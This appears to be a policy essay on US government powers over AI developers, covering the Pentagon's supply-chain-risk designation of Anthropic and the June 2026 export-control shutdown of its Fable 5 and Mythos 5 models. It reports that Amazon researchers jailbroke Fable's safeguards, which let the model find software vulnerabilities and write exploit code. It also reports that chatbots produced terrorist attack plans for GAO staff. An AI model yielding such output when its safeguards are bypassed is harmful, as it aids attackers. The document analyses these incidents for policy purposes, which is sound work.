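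Political scientists say that voluntary regulation often works "in the shadow of hierarchy", meaning that companies regulate themselves because they expect the state to step in if they don't. In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (2008), Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert studied voluntary environmental agreements in Europe's plastics and paper industries and found that a credible threat of legislation made companies more willing to regulate themselves.

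In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite describe how a regulator can use the threat of penalties. In their "enforcement pyramid", the regulator starts with persuasion and moves up through warnings, fines and criminal charges to taking away a company's licence. It moves back down when the company cooperates. For example, a restaurant inspector who has the power to close a kitchen can usually get a fridge replaced just by asking.

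The theory partly fits AI. A developer that lets CAISI test its models knows that the government has harsher options. But the American pyramid has few middle steps. If a developer skips a test it promised to run, officials can complain or use a drastic power that Congress meant for something else. Developers may reasonably doubt that officials would go that far over a minor failure. The European Commission has more middle steps, because it can demand documents and fine a developer before it restricts a model.

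A threat also has to be linked to the behaviour the state wants to discourage. Anthropic let the government test its models and published a safety framework, but it still received one of the harshest penalties available to a federal buyer because the Pentagon thought the company's restrictions were too strict. Other developers could conclude that cooperating on safety won't protect them.

| Power | What triggers it | How fast it works | Who can challenge it |
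|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | A finding that an export, or help for someone abroad, threatens national security | At once, by private letter | The company, on narrow grounds |
| Defense Production Act | A finding that an order serves national defence | Two or three weeks to accept or reject an order | The company, in federal court |
| Supply-chain designation | A finding that a supplier might sabotage or manipulate government systems | Days, if officials declare the matter urgent | The supplier |
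| Consumer-protection investigation | Suspected unfair or deceptive conduct | Often years before a final order | The company, at each stage |

### Export controls and private letters

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export, so the law can apply within a developer's own US offices.

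Commerce usually publishes a list of what it controls. But it can also send a company a private letter informing it that a particular activity needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce can do this when it finds that the activity may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. It has regularly sent these "is-informed" letters to American companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China.

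Just Security considers the Export Control Reform Act the most likely legal basis for the June 2026 restriction on two Anthropic models, and calls the order's breadth unprecedented. Such orders typically cover named customers or a particular use, but this one reportedly covered every foreign national in the world.

Private letters let officials act before a danger becomes public, which is useful if the danger is a flaw criminals could exploit. But other developers can't learn from letters they haven't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether Commerce treats similar companies alike.

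### The Defense Production Act

The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies fill government orders before other customers' orders if national defence requires it. A company that wilfully refuses commits a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened in February 2026 to use the act to make Anthropic supply its model, Claude, without restrictions. The Commerce Department's rules generally let a supplier reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that an unrestricted Claude was a different product and that its limits on use were regular terms. But the rules also let Commerce require a supplier to accept such an order, so the outcome would have been uncertain.

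The Defense Production Act is better suited to making a company supply a model than to stopping a release. The government can also use it to obtain information, as Biden's 2023 executive order did by requiring developers to report large training runs and safety test results. Trump rescinded the order, but a later president could issue a similar one if Congress keeps renewing the act, most of which would otherwise expire.

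### The FTC and broken promises

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so the attack was probably not the original reason for it.

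The FTC could fill part of the gap in the middle of the enforcement pyramid. If a developer tells customers that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities but secretly skips the tests, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. The agency would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them. Vague frameworks protect developers here, as they do under California's law.

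The FTC can demand documents and testimony, but a company can ask it to narrow the demand, and only a court can enforce it. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, so it seeks an order that governs the company's future conduct, and can seek fines if the company breaks that order. These orders can be strict. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance, after the FTC accused it of failing to prevent harm from false matches.

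The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. A developer that gets a request from the Force may keep in mind that one of the Force's leaders is investigating the industry.

### How the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk

The government can also influence a company as its customer. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military users already banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon insisted on being allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

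The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute escalated at a meeting on 24 February 2026. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

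Just Security dates the designation to February, while The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) dates it to March. The difference arises because the government acted in stages:

- On 27 February Trump told every federal agency on social media to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company.
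- On 3 March Hegseth signed formal determinations under two procurement laws.
- On 4 March Anthropic received official notice.

At least a dozen agencies had begun to stop using Claude by early March. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### The government's case and Anthropic's

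The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the military, not a supplier, should decide, within the law, how to fight a war. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company's leaders had told him officials would have to call in real time to request an exception to its limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. In April the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote that the military needed "full access" to any model in its sensitive systems, according to MeriTalk.

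The Pentagon also worried that a developer might train a new model to refuse certain military tasks, and that testers might not notice until soldiers needed the model. At the oral argument in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. It had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It also submitted evidence that it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon tested each new version first. The government did not rebut this evidence.

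The Pentagon had a good reason to choose another supplier but a much weaker reason to call Anthropic a security threat. On 4 March, the day the notice arrived, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April the National Security Agency reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model. Officials would have been unlikely to do either if they had expected the company to sabotage them.

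### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the designation it was reviewing. It upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*).

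| | California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law used for the designation | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Is a hostile motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Because of the contract dispute |
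| Did Anthropic have a right to respond first? | Yes | No, a later chance was enough |

The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible because the statutes are worded differently. The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions in California, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The courts' views of the government's motive are much harder to reconcile. Lin relied on a Pentagon memo that said the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the years in which Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety without retaliation.

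The majority in Washington held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, whatever its reasons. National Law Review warns that this reading could cover ordinary commercial features, such as a software company's ability to cut off customers who don't pay. It is also a problem for AI safety, because an official could now cite a model's refusals of dangerous requests as a reason to exclude its developer. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in her dissent that the government could label any contractor a risk for enforcing lawful restrictions that officials disliked.

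The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order that contractors end all business with Anthropic. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but Anthropic can sell to the rest of the government.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It also said the ruling conflicted with the court's precedents on fair procedure. In August, in a case about the Chinese firm Hesai, the same court had held that the government should normally notify a company before labelling it a security risk.

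The administration opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December.

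### When does persuasion become coercion?

Officials may criticise a company and try to persuade it, but the First Amendment limits their power to threaten it over speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent distributors lists of books it considered unsuitable for young people. Its letters mentioned possible prosecution, and police officers visited to ask what the distributors had done about the books. The commission couldn't ban a book or punish anyone itself, but the Supreme Court found unlawful censorship because the distributors had good reason to feel threatened.

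The court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association accused New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, of telling an insurer that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously held that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment. An official violates it when their conduct, in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts commonly consider the official's tone, their power over the company, whether the company felt threatened and whether the official mentioned consequences. Lin cited *Vullo* when she rejected the Pentagon's argument that a contract negotiation could not involve protected speech.

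*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) makes it hard for anyone other than the target of government pressure to sue over it. Two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court rejected their case without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. The platforms had their own reasons to remove posts, and the plaintiffs couldn't link particular removals to particular officials or show that they were likely to be harmed again.

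A hospital that wanted access to a delayed AI model would face the same difficulty, because developers often delay models for their own reasons. The developer would have a better chance, since it knows what the official said and why it delayed the model.

### Export orders and the courts

A company that receives an export-control letter has fewer grounds to challenge it in court than Anthropic had in California. Judge Lin ruled partly under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn federal decisions that are arbitrary or poorly reasoned. Section 4821 of Title 50 exempts decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from that kind of review.

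The company can still argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or clearly went beyond the powers Congress gave it. The second argument rarely works. Commerce had put Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, on a trade blacklist over alleged forced labour. Changji Esquel argued that the law didn't allow blacklisting for human rights abuses. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the listing, because Changji Esquel would have had to show an obvious and extreme error rather than just a better reading of the statute.

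Judges are badly placed to second-guess secret intelligence about a weapon, so the exemption has some justification. But it applies equally to an order based on a misunderstanding of how a model works. Lin found that the Pentagon's case against Anthropic rested on such a misunderstanding, which the company could easily have corrected if officials had asked.

### A phone call before a launch

Suppose a White House official phones a developer ten days before a launch and asks it to wait a month so the government can do more tests. She adds that the developer's Pentagon contract is up for renewal in the spring. The legal position depends on what she says and why.

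| What the official says | Probable legal position |
|---|---|
| "Please wait a month." | Lawful persuasion |
| "Please wait. Your contract is up for renewal, isn't it?" | Unclear, and depends on her tone and her power over the contract |
| "Wait, or you'll lose the contract, because this model can attack networks." | A threat, but perhaps not one aimed at speech |
| "Stop criticising our AI policy, or you'll lose the contract." | Probably unlawful |

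The mention of the contract in the actual call could be a threat or a clumsy reminder. A court would probably be more inclined to see it as a threat if the official had a say in the renewal, or if the Pentagon had recently dropped another developer that refused a request.

Even a clear threat might not violate the First Amendment, because *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* protect only speech. A developer could argue that releasing a model is speech, as some courts have held about publishing computer code, but the law on AI models is unsettled. If the official is concerned only about hacking, the developer might do better under procurement law, by arguing that the Pentagon dropped it for a reason unrelated to the contract.

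The official also has the advantage in evidence and time. Anthropic won its first court order 17 days after it sued, helped by angry public posts from the president and the defence secretary. But a private phone call may leave no record except the developer's notes. The month might be nearly over before a judge had heard both sides, and the developer would still need the government's goodwill for its next model.

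## What happened when the US government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026, US officials phoned Anthropic and, according to a source at the company, gave it 90 minutes to withdraw two models it had released three days earlier. The Commerce Department then sent a letter that afternoon, and by about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched both models off for every customer. Fable 5, the more widely used of the two, stayed offline until 1 July.

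### Three days on the market

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its filters passed many requests about hacking or biology to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets them use Anthropic's Mythos models to find and fix flaws in their own software. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reported that the new model scored 53.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, compared with 45.7% for Opus 4.8.

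The government knew about the release in advance. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total helping to attack Fable's safeguards before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one trick that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. One person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. Another told Axios only that Anthropic had notified officials several times and they had not objected. It's unclear what approval would have meant, since the executive order of 2 June had just stated that none was required.

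Officials already distrusted Anthropic over who could use its earlier Mythos model. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and that Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut the firm off when the government asked. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration first threatened export controls over this case, weeks before anyone found a flaw in Fable. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency controls before the release.

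### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic about the flaw. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but it also builds its own models. On 11 June its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

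Amazon competes with Anthropic, so its complaint deserves some suspicion, but it also had a lot to lose if Anthropic's best product disappeared. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected his remarks to lead to export controls.

Sources disagree about what happened on 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no earlier sign that it saw Fable as a national security threat. Officials say Anthropic dismissed the problem, while a source close to the company denies that Anthropic refused to fix it. These sources are anonymous, and each side has a reason to blame the other.

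At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign staff in the United States. Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

When Amodei phoned Lutnick that night and said the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The export restriction therefore cut off American users too. Developers' automated jobs froze halfway through, and companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones.

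### How serious was the flaw?

With the safeguards bypassed, Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could do the same. In the company's tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, produced the same exploit demonstration.

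Anthropic, an interested party that was selling the model and preparing to sell shares to the public, ran these comparisons itself. However, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the restrictions. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* described the abilities in Amazon's report as "by all accounts" not cutting-edge. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. Anthropic had given her the report, though, and it is unclear how many of the letter's signatories had read it.

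Even if Anthropic's comparisons are right, they don't settle the matter. Amazon's researchers may have obtained only what weaker models already offered, but the same method might still have unlocked abilities that only a Mythos-class model has.

Anthropic deliberately set Fable's filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and says the reported jailbreak unlocked only requests within this margin. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, claimed the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, concluded that the case for such a broad ban depended on whether the filters were good enough, a factual question the two sides disputed.

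A fairly simple experiment could have narrowed the disagreement. Testers could have taken hacking tasks that Opus 4.8 fails but Mythos 5 solves, and counted how many Fable 5 solved with the bypass. Anthropic's description of the flaw as minor would have looked right if Fable 5 solved none, but if it solved most of them, it would hardly have mattered that Haiku could reproduce one demonstration. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published such a test.

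CAISI was well placed to run it, but accounts of its findings also differ. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". The US official who spoke to Axios said CAISI and the NSA had rejected Anthropic's first changes as not good enough. Both statements could be true, because safeguards can be stronger than any competitor's and still fall short of what officials want. CAISI could clear this up by publishing its results, but in June it had stopped publishing on White House orders.

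### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter referred to a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story. The letter did not say what those services might do with them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also calls it odd that the letter cited a rule about a defined set of countries but barred nationals of every foreign country, including allies.

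Officials gave other reasons to the press. They cited Amazon's jailbreak and said the government needed a few weeks to protect its own systems before a model this capable was widely available. An official told Axios that rival models were not the same kind of threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

Each reason implies a different way to end the restriction. If the danger was foreign spies, Anthropic needed to know its customers better. If it was the jailbreak, Anthropic needed a better filter. If the government was buying time, no change to the model would help. Fable returned to users worldwide with a better filter, so the jailbreak was probably the main concern. The government had allowed Mythos 5 back a few days earlier for a list of known organisations, which fits the worry about spies.

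It is also unclear how much the government checked before it acted. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation", not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). He said CAISI, not his bureau, did that kind of assessment. A White House official said the administration had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings, according to *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*. But Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday and the letter went out on Friday afternoon, so any tests prompted by his report took about a day at most.

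### What did Anthropic agree to?

By 16 June, talks in Washington had stalled. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) argues that nobody can build a useful model that is impossible to jailbreak, so demanding perfect safeguards would have kept Fable offline indefinitely. The two sides instead agreed on a better filter and a set of promises.

On 26 June, Lutnick granted the first clearance, letting Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a passage in which Lutnick reserved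 the right to change the list "at any time".

The government thus released the version with fewer safeguards first. That order is understandable, because officials could check the organisations that would use Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5 and only its filters could prevent misuse. The Pentagon and the NSA also still had to agree to Fable's release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Commerce had imposed the controls without an interagency review, which Kessler said this kind of letter did not require, but several agencies had to be satisfied before it lifted them.

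Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. He wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

According to Anthropic, the new filter blocks over 99% of attempts to use the method that Amazon reported. This is a good result, but it is little evidence of how well the filter blocks other methods. Even with this method, if 1% of independent attempts got through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The real risk is probably lower, because Anthropic says that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and it also watches accounts for patterns of misuse. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Security staff who use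 Fable to defend networks are likely to notice this most, and some had already complained that the original filters were too strict.

Anthropic also published four commitments, which it says combine existing work with new proposals. It does not label each item, but its wording suggests the following division.

| Commitment | What existed before | What appears to be new |
|---|---|---|
| Early access | Government testing of models and safeguards before release | Expanded access, with Anthropic staff working alongside the testers |
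| Information sharing | Contact with several agencies | Threat reports before publication; a part in the clearinghouse for software flaws created by the June order |
| Joint research | Some joint work on AI security | Dedicated teams and a large allocation of computing power |
| A common industry standard | No earlier work mentioned | A shared voluntary standard for security and evaluation |

The early access mostly extends what Anthropic was already doing when it received the order. The computing power could be more valuable, given CAISI's small budget.

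Lutnick described Anthropic's side of the deal slightly differently. According to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, his letter said that the company had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to "work diligently" with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He could reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic failed to keep these commitments, whereas the White House Accord has no penalty for broken promises. But "work diligently" is vague enough that Lutnick, who would judge whether Anthropic had complied, could find a breach almost whenever he wanted to.

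### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The dispute escalated partly because developers and governments had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The current proposal scores each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
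| Breadth | It works for a few narrow tasks | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

For the worst cases, such as a jailbreak that criminals are already using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to start deploying protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock.

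On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two criteria. Sacks's claim about a cyber weapon implies a high score on at least the first. The scale would have shown both sides which facts they needed to check, although it would not have settled who was right. An official who rated the capability gain as high would have had to name something that weaker models could not do.

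Anthropic has not said how its proposal would combine the four scores, or what score would justify taking a model offline. The companies drafting the proposal would also grade their own products' failures. The first criterion could become more lenient over time, because it compares a jailbreak with whatever is already available. If several developers release models that help hackers, the next jailbreak will score lower even though hacking has become easier. The comparison with competitors' models in Google DeepMind's safety framework has the same problem.

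### Did the government also hold back GPT-5.6?

On 26 June, the day of the first Mythos 5 clearance, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models to a small group of partners instead of the public. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that OpenAI did this at the US government's request, after showing officials its plans and the models' capabilities. The company had told the government about the partners' participation and hoped to release the models widely within weeks. It said this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

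In its statement, OpenAI did not say whether officials could reject a partner. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government was approving access customer by customer, which would give officials much more control than receiving a list. The Next Web also called this the first launch of an American frontier model under a government-managed access list, but the administration had already approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations for Mythos.

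The GPT-5.6 case is harder to classify than Fable's. OpenAI agreed to a request, so on a strict reading the government did not intervene directly. But officials made the request within two weeks of shutting down a competitor's best models, and *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) describes OpenAI as acting under pressure from the administration. If officials did approve each customer, they were setting conditions on the release, regardless of what the arrangement was called. On 3 July, two days after Fable's return, the wider release of GPT-5.6 was still on hold and OpenAI was in daily technical talks with the government.

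### Did testing lead to the order, or did a missing procedure?

The government restricted Fable 5 ten days after saying it did not require models to be cleared before release, and after its own testers had examined the model. The testing may have led to the restriction. Officials who have seen what a model can do may find it hard to leave the release decision to a company, and one official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would now have to go through the administration. CAISI and the NSA also helped decide when Anthropic's fixes were good enough.

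But the tests before release apparently produced no objection. The report that alarmed officials came from Amazon, and any tests the government itself ran on 12 June were a response to that report. No public evidence suggests that officials would have stopped Fable if Jassy hadn't mentioned it.

Officials may instead have improvised. The June order deals with access before release and has no step for flaws found afterwards. The agencies also had not finished the framework, so Anthropic had little to follow when officials accused it of failing to "honor" the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but objects that this decision followed no formal test or agreed threshold. Anthropic's position was similar. Two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory testing by qualified third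 parties, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

The lack of a procedure helps explain why officials used export controls, but it is a weaker explanation for why they acted so fast. They could have left Fable online for a week while Anthropic built the filter, especially if other models could find the same vulnerabilities. The lack of a procedure also doesn't explain why officials held back GPT-5.6 before release, when no jailbreak had been publicly reported. Distrust of Anthropic was probably part of the reason they moved so quickly. Officials had threatened the company with the same controls weeks earlier, and one source told Axios that the solution might come down to a change of attitude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon, although a White House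 official said that dispute was unrelated.

The view that officials improvised fits the start of the case better, while testing mattered more at the end. The evaluators gave officials a way to lift the controls, but don't seem to have given them their reason for imposing the controls. Without CAISI, Lutnick would have had to rely on Anthropic's word or Amazon's, and the models might have stayed offline longer.

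The order also changed other developers' choice about whether to cooperate voluntarily. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path in the June order. But Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before its release and still received the letter.

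## Does oversight by evaluation grow into direct intervention?

When Trump signed the June 2026 order, lawyers warned their clients that its voluntary review might not stay voluntary. Ropes & Gray wrote that once most of an industry joins a voluntary framework, it tends to become the standard everyone has to meet in practice. Ten days later, the government shut down two of Anthropic's models. The lawyers may have been right, but the timing doesn't prove that the order led to the shutdown.

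### A claim that can fail

The claim that oversight leads to control is too vague to test. A more precise claim is that a state that regularly evaluates frontier models moves up the five levels of influence more often than it would if it faced the same dangers without evaluating the models.

Evaluation leads to intervention only if testing a model makes a government more likely to restrict it, so a restriction that follows a test is not enough evidence by itself. The claim that evaluation leads to intervention would be doubtful if countries that test many models intervened no more often than equally worried countries that test few, or if interventions usually started with a competitor's complaint or an election instead of a test result.

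### Who expects growth, and who expects the reverse

Some writers expect "soft nationalization", in which the state gains control over a private AI developer's decisions without taking over the company. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the United States is already on this path. It predicts that the government will first gain visibility through reporting and evaluations, then set conditions on who can use a model, and later bring developers into classified and military work. A formal takeover would become a serious option only if these steps failed or a crisis struck.

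The Cairo Review lists four events that could speed this up: a model with dangerous new abilities, a major advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on AI, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough. Evaluation could reveal the dangerous abilities, but learning about an advance too late would be a failure of evaluation, and the other two events don't depend on evaluation. The essay predicts that state control will grow, more through "ad hoc crisis response" than through legislation, but it doesn't claim that evaluation will be the main cause.

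R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* uses "soft" nationalization differently, to mean government shareholdings and wealth-sharing partnerships, and opposes both. In early June, Trump showed interest in public stakes in leading developers. A small shareholding might bring the state money without giving it any say over a launch, so it differs from the power to withdraw a model.

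The lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues are more cautious. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, they say only that the June framework "could provide a foundation" for more substantial oversight. They add that developers that stay out may be at a disadvantage when competing for government contracts. That would already take the state from learning to penalising. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), the research firm Gartner described the Anthropic order as the first time a government had blocked a model that customers were already using, and said it probably wouldn't be the last.

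Others expect the reverse. Lawfare suggests that developers might avoid heavier formal requirements by letting the government prepare for a dangerous model. In Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), sources at leading AI companies gave a similar reason for cooperating. On this view, officials who understand a model have less need to stop it. Both sides could be partly right, because cooperation might delay a law for years and still leave officials better prepared to act when something goes wrong.

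### Why testing might lead to intervention

Officials who know about a danger are easier to blame if they do nothing. In May 2026 the administration wanted to avoid the political fallout from a devastating AI-enabled cyberattack, according to a New York Times report in Citizen Digital's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release*. Tests add to this political risk by documenting dangers. In November the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found that the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had not stopped its staff from developing detailed plans for terrorist attacks (Dille 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*). The office can't restrict a model, but officials would find it hard to claim they hadn't been warned if someone carried out such an attack.

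This pressure works only if Congress or the public can find out what officials knew. CAISI's unpublished results put much less pressure on the White House than the Government Accountability Office's published results do.

Setting a threshold also creates pressure to act, because people will ask what it is for if nothing happens when a model crosses it. The June order sets a threshold but leaves the consequence open. The Cairo Review argues that once officials decide a model has crossed a threshold, the debate quickly moves from what the model can do to who may release it.

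Testing also gives officials staff and routines that they can use for other purposes. For instance, they could use a list of trusted partners to exclude everyone else. By mid-June, several AI executives reportedly believed that the government expected early access to their models and constant consultation around major launches, although no law required either.

Crises can then make temporary powers permanent. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs argued that government expands during a war or depression and shrinks afterwards, but not all the way back. This is called the ratchet effect, after a mechanism that lets a wheel turn in only one direction. Econlib's *Government Growth* gives the example of New York City's rent controls, which date from the Second World War. Hall and Yonk's *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (2025) describes Higgs's book as an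 explanation of how American government grew in the twentieth century.

The evidence for the ratchet is disputed. In a discussion on Econlib (2014), one reader thought most crises had raised public spending only temporarily, with the Great Depression as the exception. Another said the answer can depend on where the trend line starts. Higgs argues in the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* that a study must look at the government's scope and power as well as its spending. His point applies well to AI, because an order to withdraw a model costs taxpayers almost nothing. But this broader test makes the theory harder to refute, since after any crisis someone can probably find a power that survived.

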